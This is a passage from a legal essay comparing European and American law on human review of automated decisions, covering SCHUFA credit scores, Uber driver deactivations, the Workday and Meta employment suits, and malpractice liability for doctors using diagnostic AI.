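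A court should therefore ask what happens when the score and the rest of the file disagree. According to PayTechLaw, the Wiesbaden court observed that a deficient score almost always led to refusal, even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile.

Consumer groups think this kind of reliance is common. *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, a position paper from the German consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, describes how companies set their own score thresholds and often refuse contracts to people who don't meet them. A threshold that staff can't override is an easy case for a court, but most banks can say that their staff also consider other factors.

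### Refusals with no human at all

The first prominent penalties after the judgment were against companies with no human in the process. In Austria, a consumer applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The supplier confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part, according to the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen.

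In September 2025 the authority ruled that each company had made an automated decision. It accepted that the supplier's screening was necessary for entering into a contract, which is one of the exceptions in Article 22, and reprimanded the supplier only for failing to inform the applicant properly. KSV1870 could not use that exception because it had no contract with the applicant. It also had neither the applicant's consent nor a law authorising the score. The authority therefore banned KSV1870 from calculating scores about the applicant for use in automated decisions, unless the applicant consents.

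Later that month, the data protection commissioner in Hamburg announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company that had used algorithms to reject credit card applications, including some from people with good credit. The law firm Clyde & Co (2025), in *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine*, explains that the fine was for failing to give applicants adequate reasons when they asked, not for the automation itself. The company's cooperation reduced the amount.

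Neither case shows much about how carefully a reviewer has to work, because neither involved a reviewer. If Unsere Wasserkraft had employed someone to make a real decision on each application, its own part of the process might have fallen outside Article 22. Someone who merely approved the software's refusals would have helped the company less. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, an article on the law after SCHUFA, concludes that nominal review fails if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it.

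If the supplier's employee usually followed the score, KSV1870 would still have made an automated decision, even though a human had signed every refusal. The agency therefore has an interest in its customers' staff sometimes departing from its scores.

### What German courts asked for

Before 2026, German courts applied the same test but disagreed about what evidence could satisfy it. Several regional courts, which hear cases at first instance, were willing to infer lenders' behaviour from how the credit market works. The regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, 2025) reasoned that companies pay for scores because they use them, and presumed that the score had been decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise. The claimant also had evidence of specific refusals, some of which referred to the score. According to PayTechLaw, the court thought it very unusual for lenders in highly automated mass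 lending to approve someone with a negative SCHUFA result, although other factors might count in larger loans. The court awarded €3,000 for several violations.

The regional court in Bamberg relied on letters from banks and on the commercial use of the score. It awarded €1,000 and prohibited SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score by exclusively automated means. The regional court in Leipzig went further and held that an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough. SCHUFA said it would appeal all three judgments. Logan reports in *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* that a court in Bremen also awarded €1,000 to a man who had been unable to get rental and insurance contracts.

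The higher regional courts, which hear appeals, wanted proof of how the particular refusal was decided. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), SCHUFA had reported the claimant to three lenders as a "very critical risk", with an estimated chance below 4 per cent of meeting his obligations. The Nuremberg court still would not assume that the score had decided anything. In its view, a decision is not automated if the score is one criterion among several and the lender can really depart from it. The Munich court, in OLG München (2025), likewise required claimants to set out a specific decision that had rested mainly on the score.

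These courts had a decent argument. German law requires lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay, which means considering evidence such as income and assets. If staff obey that law, the score can't be the only factor. But staff who must consider other evidence may still give it little weight. A bank could collect payslips from every applicant and still refuse everyone below its score threshold.

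### The objection that applicants cannot see inside the bank

This disagreement was foreseeable. Within days of the judgment, Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring"*, pointed out that the Court had not explained when a score stops being decisive or how anyone could prove it. The applicant knows only that the bank refused the loan. The bank knows how its staff treat scores but has no reason to volunteer this, and the agency knows how it calculated the score but perhaps not how the bank used it. On the strict approach, an applicant therefore needed the bank's internal records to establish a right meant to give people information they lacked.

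The German Federal Court of Justice (BGH) gave a fairly good answer on 21 October 2026. The claimant in the lead case had received a table of scores from SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that, in response to enquiries from the same bank, SCHUFA put his chance of meeting his obligations at anywhere from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, without explaining the difference. He wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated these numbers.

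The BGH held that he had a right to an explanation only if a third party had relied decisively on a score. But it made such reliance much easier to prove. If an applicant shows that the agency sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision about a contract followed soon afterwards, a court will presume that the score was decisive unless the agency proves otherwise. The BGH expressly rejected the stricter approach of six higher regional courts, including those in Nuremberg and Munich. It also rejected the argument based on banks' duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

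The presumption puts the burden on SCHUFA, which could use its contracts with banks to require them to record why they refuse applicants. To rebut the presumption, SCHUFA would presumably need evidence about the individual refusal, such as a loan officer's note that the applicant's income was too low. Bank records that contain only the score would be little help.

The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since a bank can receive a low score and refuse the loan for an unrelated reason. That risk of error seems acceptable when the applicant is asking for an explanation. It is less obvious that the same rule should apply to a claim for damages, and the BGH was not deciding such a claim. Claimants seeking damages may still face the stricter case law.

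The claimant did not win outright either. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that the BGH partly overturned the judgments in four parallel cases and sent them back for another hearing. The higher regional court in Dresden had not asked whether any lender had relied on the scores before it ordered SCHUFA to explain its weighting. Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects to this part of the ruling, because people can find out how a score works only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of it. Applicants would rather learn about any mistake by SCHUFA before that happens.

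In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score with 12 published criteria in place of about 250 data points. Huertas notes that consumers can check it for free and in principle recalculate it. But only about a quarter of the companies using SCHUFA's industry scores had switched by then, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Consumers also cannot tell from the new score where a particular bank sets its threshold or how often its staff make exceptions.

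### What an explanation has to contain

The Court of Justice had already ruled in February 2025 on what the explanation must contain, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to understand the procedure and principles actually applied, including which personal data had been used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough. One acceptable method might be to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

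If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs both sides' interests. SCHUFA told OQ that the factors and weights were secret, but that answer is no longer enough by itself to justify refusing an explanation.

Applying this ruling, the BGH found SCHUFA's tables inadequate for any score that counted as an automated decision. The tables graded types of data from "++" down to a minus sign. Pfitzer explains that SCHUFA would also have to say how it arrived at those grades and weighted the types against one another, and explain obvious oddities such as very different scores for the same person. It would not have to describe every step of the calculation.

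The BGH found no right under the GDPR to information about how scientifically reliable the scoring model is. An applicant could learn why their score was low without learning how often SCHUFA is wrong about people like them. They would need to know that to argue that the bank's staff had trusted the score too much.

In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered another dispute about explaining a score. The agency argued that the explanation had to relate to a specific decision, and that a score's possible contribution to some unspecified decision was not enough. The court responded by restating the SCHUFA test, under which profiling is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides what a third party does.

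Germany has also introduced a new provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which came into force on 20 November 2026. It was meant to supply the legal authorisation that the Wiesbaden court doubted the old law provided. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) supported that aim but complained that the draft still did not provide legal certainty. If the provision satisfies EU law, disputes should shift from whether SCHUFA may calculate scores automatically to whether it offers adequate safeguards.

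Those safeguards must include a right to human intervention by the organisation responsible for the automated decision. If the score itself counts as the decision, that seems to mean intervention by someone at the credit agency. That person could examine the calculation, which a loan officer can't do, but would know much less about the loan.

### American lenders have to give reasons

US lending law applies whether or not a human made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also requires them to send an adverse-action notice to people they turn down. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

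A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when an American lender refuses someone because of a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the customer that the agency did not make the decision, which is the same argument SCHUFA made in its defence.

Under these rules, an American loan officer may therefore follow a score every time, provided that the lender gives accurate reasons and does not discriminate. The reasons must be the ones that actually led to the refusal, so an officer who defers to a score cannot invent a more sensible-sounding explanation afterwards. One clear advantage for applicants is that they are entitled to reasons without first having to show that software made the decision. But the lender does not have to let a human reconsider the case.

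The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. That duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars. Federal policy on discrimination, however, has become less strict. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in November 2025 the bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B.

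States can still bring cases under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell. She alleged that Earnest's underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. She also alleged that Earnest had a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and that it had not tested its models adequately for unfair effects. Having a loan officer approve each refusal would not have solved these problems if the officer had applied the same rule and trusted the same model.

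## Managers who approve automated firing and hiring decisions: Uber, Workday and Meta

The Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA's scores without examining what the bank's staff had done with OQ's application. Eight months earlier, in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had decided a case that depended largely on what Uber's staff had done. Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and ended their contracts, and said that trained employees had investigated first. For three of the drivers, the court found that Uber had not shown that these employees had done much.

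American claimants usually argue instead about why people were rejected or laid off, or which groups this happened to more often. In federal court in California, job applicants have sued Workday, whose software screens applications, and employees have sued Meta over layoffs, mainly on these grounds.

### How Uber deactivated the drivers

Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time, for example, could be a sign of what Uber called cancellation fraud. Depending on how serious the pattern was, a flagged driver either received a warning or was investigated by Uber's risk team.

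*Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie* (Zwenne, 2023) quotes the Dutch rulings, including the company's account of those investigations. According to the company, employees followed internal protocols that listed indicators of different kinds of fraud, and also considered any other facts they judged relevant from experience. Two employees had to agree that there was a consistent pattern of fraud before permanently deactivating an account. If they disagreed, a third investigated.

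Uber sent the drivers messages saying that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one message, sent to the third claimant, described what the driver had supposedly done. The drivers sued under Article 22 of the GDPR, with support from a union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. They argued that software had made the decisions and that nobody had given them a chance to respond.

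In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Uber. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*, the court accepted the company's explanation as showing "meaningful human intervention". Uber's procedure required two reviewers to agree, which would have caught many mistakes if they worked independently. For example, if each wrongly confirmed 30 per cent of false flags, both would wrongly confirm only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). But if both read the same file with the same protocol, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a second review would add little.

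### What Uber failed to show

The appeal court reversed that result for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. It started with Uber's privacy statement, which told users that the company made automated decisions when it deactivated people identified as fraudulent. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the vague wording of the messages also counted against Uber, because someone who had really investigated a driver should have been able to say what the driver had done.

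The court found very little evidence about the reviewers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had. Uber had also not explained how their work influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court also mentioned that the team was in Kraków, Poland, which seems a weak point by itself, since reviewers can read a file just as well there as in London.

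The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the intervention was "much more than a purely symbolic act". *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, from the drivers' union ADCU, says the court found that the review was nothing more than symbolic, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* says much the same. Both go further than the court did, because Uber's failure to prove real review does not establish that there was none. The employees may have spent an hour on each driver, in which case Uber lost because it could not or would not describe their work in enough detail.

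Uber argued that revealing its anti-fraud methods would help cheats evade them and competitors copy them. But such secrecy also makes it hard for a company to prove that a human applied its methods properly. The court accepted that trade secrets deserve some protection but not that they justified telling the drivers nothing. It ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight at an aggregate level.

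### When an interview was enough

Uber won against the third claimant. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, neither side disputed that an employee had interviewed this driver before the deactivation. The court considered that enough to make actual human intervention plausible.

One conversation with the driver is a fairly weak test, because a company could try to meet it with a five-minute call from someone unwilling to change the outcome. But an interview can give the reviewer evidence that isn't in the file, such as a good reason for the cancelled rides, so it is probably a better sign of real review than Uber's two-signature rule.

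The third claimant also lost the right to an explanation, because the court held that the GDPR provision the drivers relied on covers only solely automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises this reading because people may need to understand how an algorithm works even when a human takes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020. On the Amsterdam court's reading, an employer that adds a real reviewer also no longer has to explain the software under that provision, which leaves the worker relying on the reviewer to have understood it.

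### Small decisions that add up

Article 22 also requires the decision to have a legal or similarly significant effect. In 2021 the district court found that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers, without any human involvement, after a fraud signal. But a driver could end the block by contacting an Uber employee, so the court did not consider the effect significant enough.

The appeal court took a broader view of other systems in a companion judgment about drivers' requests for their data. Uber automatically matched drivers with passengers and set the fare for each ride. The court considered these matches and fares together, since each matters little by itself, and found that they determined how much work drivers got and what they earned. In a third judgment that day, the court ordered Uber's rival Ola Cabs to disclose information about the "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles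 it used to allocate work.

Uber could not practically have a person consider every fare before offering it. Under this ruling, the company must therefore qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22 or redesign such systems. The campaigners have since brought a collective action, described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, arguing that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation are prohibited and that no exception applies.

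### Penalties after the judgment

Uber did not give the drivers the explanation that the court had ordered. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties in the case of two drivers, with another €4,000 accruing each day. According to the ADCU, Uber had responded to the order mainly with more information about its human reviewers, and had argued again that the decisions were not automated. The appeal court had already decided that question in April. Evidence about the reviewers might have helped Uber before that ruling, but it did not explain the software, as the order required.

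A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* calls it the second-largest fine under the GDPR. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud and permanently removed drivers whose customer ratings stayed low.

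The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, states in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the decisions were automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore does not establish how good a human reviewer has to be. The Dutch authority treated temporary blocks as significant because drivers could not earn while they lasted, whereas the district court in 2021 had seen no lasting effect. Uber is appealing, so a court may have to choose between these views. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the authority considers the violations over and that Uber says people are now involved in these decisions.

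### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not those companies, in the Northern District of California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Suing Workday created a legal problem because US employment discrimination law mainly regulates employers. Workday said it only supplied software and its customers made the hiring decisions, an argument similar to SCHUFA's about banks. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, but let the case continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent. The federal statutes define an employer to include its agents, so anyone to whom an employer delegates a traditional hiring function, such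 as deciding which applicants to reject, can be liable.

Lin distinguished Workday's product from a spreadsheet, which sorts applicants only by the criteria the employer enters. According to the complaint, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and so took part in the decision. Lin wrote that treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She let the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to exclude anyone.

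Mobley could not observe the hiring process, so he relied partly on the timing of his rejections. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin accepted that such timing made it plausible that software had made the decision.

Timing is useful evidence at the start of a case, when a claimant only has to make an allegation plausible, but it would be weaker at trial. The recruiter might have been in another time zone, or the employer might have set a simple rule that needs no machine learning, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence. An employer can also defeat the inference by delaying its rejections until the next afternoon, without reviewing the applications any more closely.

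In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim. This let Mobley's side notify other applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had not recommended since September 2020 that they could join. Workday objected that these people had applied for different jobs at different companies, which used its software differently. It also said that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through the software during the period. Lin thought that the applicants shared one central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older people, and that the large number of people allegedly discriminated against was no reason not to notify them. In July 2025 she extended the collective to applicants whom employers had processed with HiredScore, a screening product that Workday had bought.

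Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. At this stage the judge asks only whether the applicants' situations seem similar enough to proceed as a collective, and Workday can later ask the court to break it up. The age claim is also weak because federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants, unlike existing employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Those decisions do not bind courts in California, but the disagreement gives Workday a reason to keep contesting the claim.

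### Why a careful manager is rarely a defence

Lin's rulings say little about how attentively recruiters reviewed Workday's recommendations. In a disparate-impact case, that is often beside the point. Suppose that 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people over 40 apply for jobs, and the software recommends 500 of the younger group and 300 of the older one. Managers then interview all 800 with great care and hire one in ten from each group:

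- 50 of the 1,000 younger applicants (5 per cent)
- 30 of the 1,000 older applicants (3 per cent)

The older applicants' success rate is 60 per cent of the younger applicants'. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 80 per cent is evidence of disparate impact. The managers treated everyone they met equally, but never met the 700 older applicants whom the software screened out. Those rejections could include many errors of omission, which the managers would not find by studying the shortlist more closely.

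Managers may not be able to remedy a discriminatory test by favouring the disadvantaged group later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a state agency's written test. The agency then promoted a higher proportion of Black candidates than white ones. The Supreme Court held that the promotion rates were no defence, because the test had still denied some individuals an equal chance. By the same logic, an employer could be liable for a discriminatory screening tool even if its managers hired a balanced group from those who passed.

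The employer's main defence concerns the practice rather than the reviewer. Under the statute that covers race and sex, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For age, it has the easier task of showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

How heavily the managers relied on the software can still matter, because the claimant has to prove that a particular practice caused the disparity. If the managers ignored the recommendations and read every application, a biased tool might have had no effect. The SCHUFA test also depends on the degree of reliance. If the claimant can show that the software's role cannot be separated from the managers' judgment for analysis, the main federal statute lets a court treat the whole process as one practice, so an employer cannot defeat the claim just by obscuring how the work was divided.

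An employer can also be quite careless without being liable for intentional discrimination. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any legal reason, even a bad one, or for no reason. If an American employer in Uber's position fired an employee over a mistaken fraud flag, the mistake alone would usually give that person no claim. The employee would have to show that the accusation was a pretext for an illegal motive, such as racial discrimination. Courts often accept a reason the employer honestly believed, even if it was wrong.

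The federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee is somewhat stricter. In *Smith v. Chrysler* (1998), it required the employer to have reasonably relied on particular facts it had at the time. An employer there that fired someone because of an unexplained score might struggle to meet that test. But the test only helps decide whether the stated reason was genuine, and a careless employer with no discriminatory motive still wins.

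### A biased report and a biased score

American courts have looked more closely at final decision-makers when someone else's prejudice influenced the information they relied on. Vincent Staub, a technician at Proctor Hospital in Illinois, served in the Army Reserve, and two of his supervisors resented the time this took. One gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that he said did not exist. The other later told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that he had disobeyed the warning. Buck reviewed his personnel file and fired him. Staub then complained that a supervisor had invented the original accusation out of hostility to the military, but Buck did not ask the supervisor about it.

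Nobody suggested that Buck was prejudiced. An appeals court ruled for the hospital, partly because she had looked into the matter herself and had not relied entirely on the supervisors. The Supreme Court reversed in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, motivated by hostility to military service, acts with the intent of causing a dismissal or similar penalty, and that act is a proximate cause of the result. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire.

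The Court rejected the hospital's proposed rule that an independent investigation by the decision-maker always breaks the causal link between a biased report and a dismissal. An investigation protects the employer if it leads to dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. But if the investigator takes the report into account without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it, the bias may still be a cause.

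A manager who receives a low productivity score from biased software is in much the same position as Buck was with the supervisors' report. Like Buck, the manager may have no prejudice, may check the file and may still pass on a bias that started elsewhere. But *Staub* is hard to apply here because it requires a supervisor who had a hostile motive and intended the harm, and software has no motives or intentions.

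Whether the analogy works therefore depends on how the bias got into the score. If a supervisor gives a reservist a false rating to get him fired, and software turns the rating into a score that a manager follows, *Staub* should apply almost directly. It is harder to apply if the supervisor gave the rating out of prejudice three years earlier, with no dismissal in mind. It is harder still if a model learned a pattern from thousands of old ratings, since no individual intended what happened to this employee and any one rating made very little difference. That claimant would do better to allege disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent. Not every claimant can, because the statute Staub sued under requires proof of motive.

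The Court's reasoning about investigations applies better to software. Suppose software flags an employee as unproductive, and a manager examines her work and finds three missed deadlines. Most of her colleagues missed three deadlines too, but the manager never looked at their work because the software had not flagged them. The reason for dismissing her then still depends on the score, even if the manager would have dismissed anyone for missing three deadlines. This resembles the problem with Porcha Woodruff's lineup, in which software determined whom the witness would consider. *Staub* leaves unclear whether such a reason counts as unrelated to the original bias. A manager could reduce the problem by checking some unflagged employees in the same way.

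### The Meta layoffs

In April 2026 Meta announced it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 employees sued, alleging that the company had used AI tools to choose whom to dismiss. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the tools named in the complaint, including performance review software, counts of how much employees used AI, and productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse movements and messages. The employees say these systems kept running while they were on medical, parental or disability leave. They allege that their scores fell because they were not working, and that Meta then used the scores against them.

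Meta denies this. Linh Doan, a human resources director at Meta, said in a declaration that human business leaders made the selections using neutral criteria such as job level, tenure, skills and past performance ratings. Doan also said that AI made none of the decisions and that Meta selected no claimant because of leave or disability.

Even if Doan is right that humans made every selection, that may not settle the case. The selection criteria included past performance ratings, and the employees allege that AI tools helped produce performance reviews. A leader who applied the ratings conscientiously could have unknowingly passed on a penalty for taking leave. But the employees' theory looks much weaker if the ratings came from before the leave, or from managers who did not use the disputed tools.

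The federal law on family and medical leave could help them here. In *Xin Liu v. Amway* (2003), the appeals court for the western states heard the case of a scientist who was laid off after receiving a low evaluation while on leave. It held that an employee need only show that taking protected leave was a negative factor in the decision to dismiss, and that the employer's intentions do not matter. This is a better precedent than *Staub* for an employee whose score falls because of leave, since the employee does not have to prove that a supervisor was hostile.

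In July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the dismissals while the dispute goes to arbitration. The employees had raised "serious questions going to the merits" but had not shown that they were likely to win, because the two sides' statements conflicted and neither side had been required to hand over evidence yet. Orrick thought money could later make up for most of the harm, including lost pay and health insurance. Four claimants on work visas were a possible exception, because they might have to leave the country within 60 days. Orrick asked for more information about them and left open the possibility of changing the ruling.

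### Who has to prove that the review was real

Meta's declaration resembles the account Uber gave in Amsterdam. Each company described a human procedure with sensible criteria, and each held most of the evidence about whether its staff followed it. Uber's account satisfied the first court but failed on appeal, largely because the appeal judges expected more detail.

In principle, the Dutch drivers had to prove that the decisions were solely automated. But Zwenne's extracts show that the appeal court placed a heightened duty on Uber to give reasons for denying this, because Uber held most of the information. Uber offered only a general description, so the court accepted the drivers' claim. The burden of proof stayed with the drivers, who would have had to rebut convincing records if Uber had produced them. The German Federal Court of Justice went further in October 2026, when it more or less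 shifted the burden to SCHUFA.

An American claimant gets help at a different point, through discovery. Mobley first had to allege enough to make his claim plausible, and the rejection times helped with that. A claimant who gets past that stage can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, although arbitration usually allows less of this. The claimant then has to prove that the software, or the process that included it, caused the disparity. Nobody has to prove separately that the human review was real, because real review would not by itself make a discriminatory practice lawful. California and Colorado have since adopted specific rules on automated employment decisions, and the UK's data protection regulator has examined how recruiters review such decisions.

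The same records can therefore have different effects in Amsterdam and California. Suppose a company's logs show that its managers overrode 2 per cent of the software's recommendations. This would weaken the company's case in Amsterdam, though notes of interviews and reasons for each decision might save it. In California the notes would matter less, and the claimants would probably cite the 2 per cent as proof that the software decided who got the jobs. If the managers had overridden 40 per cent, the company would have a strong defence in Amsterdam. In California it could argue that the software caused less of the disparity, but the claimants could ask whether the managers' overrides had favoured younger applicants.

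## Doctors who follow or override a diagnostic system

A low override rate would have hurt Uber's case in Amsterdam, but it would matter little in an American malpractice case, where the court asks how a doctor treated one patient and whether a competent colleague might have done the same. A doctor who gave the usual treatment is generally not liable, whether they studied the diagnostic system's advice or ignored it. In principle, the law therefore gives that advice little weight, though mock jurors in experiments have given it more.

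### How a court decides what a competent doctor would do

Because jurors don't know how a cancer specialist chooses a dose, each side in an American malpractice trial hires medical experts to describe what competent doctors in that specialty do, and the jury decides whom to believe. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Germany, where the court appoints an independent expert whose opinion is often decisive.

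The standard of care comes largely from what doctors do, so it changes only as their practice changes. When doctors disagree, many American states protect a doctor who followed an approach that a respectable minority accepts, even if most no longer use it.

When a diagnostic system is new, the experts may have little practice to describe. They can point to other signs of acceptance, such as clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, or a recommendation from a specialist society. A court would have to judge acceptance separately for each tool, because competent radiologists might routinely use software to look for brain bleeds while hardly any oncologists let software set a dose.

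### The follow-or-reject grid

In 2019 three American legal scholars, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, worked out how these rules would apply to a doctor who uses an AI system that recommends treatment. They sorted the possible cases by whether the system's advice is right for the patient, whether it matches standard care, and whether the doctor follows it. In their example, a woman has ovarian cancer and her doctor must choose between the standard dose of chemotherapy and an unusual one. One dose would help her and the other would harm her.

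| The system's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, and right | No harm, no liability | Unusual dose harms her: probably liable |
| Standard dose, but wrong | Standard dose harms her: probably not liable | No harm, no liability |
| Unusual dose, and right | No harm, no liability | Standard dose harms her: probably not liable |
| Unusual dose, but wrong | Unusual dose harms her: probably liable | No harm, no liability |

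The doctor is probably liable in only two of the eight cells, the two in which the patient received the unusual dose and was harmed. The system's advice doesn't affect the doctor's liability.

Liability law gives doctors a reason to use the system only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Suppose that the standard dose harms 20 patients in 100, and that the unusual dose the system recommends would harm only 10. A doctor who follows the recommendation prevents ten injuries but is probably liable for the ten that remain, while a doctor who gives the standard dose harms twice as many patients and is probably liable for none.

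There is a reasonable case for favouring standard treatment. Other doctors have tried it on many patients, and a court can find out what they think of it. A court would find it much harder to assess, years later, whether one doctor had good grounds to trust a new program. But the rule puts doctors who adopt a program early at a legal disadvantage, even when the program is good.

The bottom two rows are the most likely to change. If enough doctors follow a system's unusual advice, experts can testify that doing so is accepted practice, which will give a doctor who followed it and harmed a patient a defence. A doctor who kept to the old dose will probably have one too, because the respectable-minority rule also protects doctors who are slow to change. Doctors should therefore gain a defence for following the system well before they risk liability for rejecting it, although rejecting a sufficiently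 accurate system might eventually be negligent.

The grid fits choosing a treatment better than reading a scan. An oncologist can look up the standard dose, but a radiologist looking for a brain bleed has no standard answer to consult. The legal test is whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. A radiologist who overrides a correct alert therefore can't avoid liability by showing that they followed standard care, as an oncologist can.

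### Sampson v. HeartWise

Courts have decided very few cases that test any of this. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on duty of care or causation when patients blame an AI tool for an injury. Lawyers most readily cite the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), which did not decide whether the doctors had been careful.

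In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to find out whether he had inherited the heart defect that had killed his father. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic, which used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal.

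The software rated the measurements from an ultrasound of Sampson's left ventricle as normal. Saylor testified that he had read the electrocardiogram himself and reviewed HeartWise's report, but that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner essentially told him that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed 17 days later and died of a congenital heart condition.

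If the doctors were at fault, it was for an error of omission, since their software had raised no alarm. A jury would have to decide whether a competent family doctor would have looked at the film anyway, or sent a man with that family history to a cardiologist. The patient's widow, Alicia Sampson, had hired experts who partly disagreed. Her expert on the standard of care, a family doctor, accepted that the electrocardiogram could be read as normal. Her expert on causation, a cardiologist, said that the recording was too poor to interpret and that he would have asked for another. Since Saylor was a family doctor, the first expert's opinion would probably count for more in deciding whether he had been careless.

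Alicia Sampson sued the doctors, the clinic and HeartWise for negligence, and the clinic and HeartWise for fraud. The trial judge granted summary judgment to all the defendants. The Alabama Supreme Court revived the negligence claims against the doctors and the clinic, but only because they had never asked for summary judgment on those claims.

The negligence claim against HeartWise failed. According to Hogan Lovells, the licence made clear that the clinic was responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so the developer owed no duty of care on those matters. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar argument from SCHUFA, but a vendor could still use it in Alabama to leave the reviewer with the risk.

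The court also revived the fraud claim against HeartWise, because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on the company's claims about its programme. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the developer as not liable because its licence left final decisions to doctors. But the revived claim suggests that a vendor that advertises software as a way to find heart disease may be liable for the advertisement, even if the licence calls the software a mere aid.

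*Sampson* also binds only Alabama's courts, and the software in the case seems to have applied fixed screening protocols to measurements, a much simpler task than reading a scan.

### Mock jurors and the cancer patient

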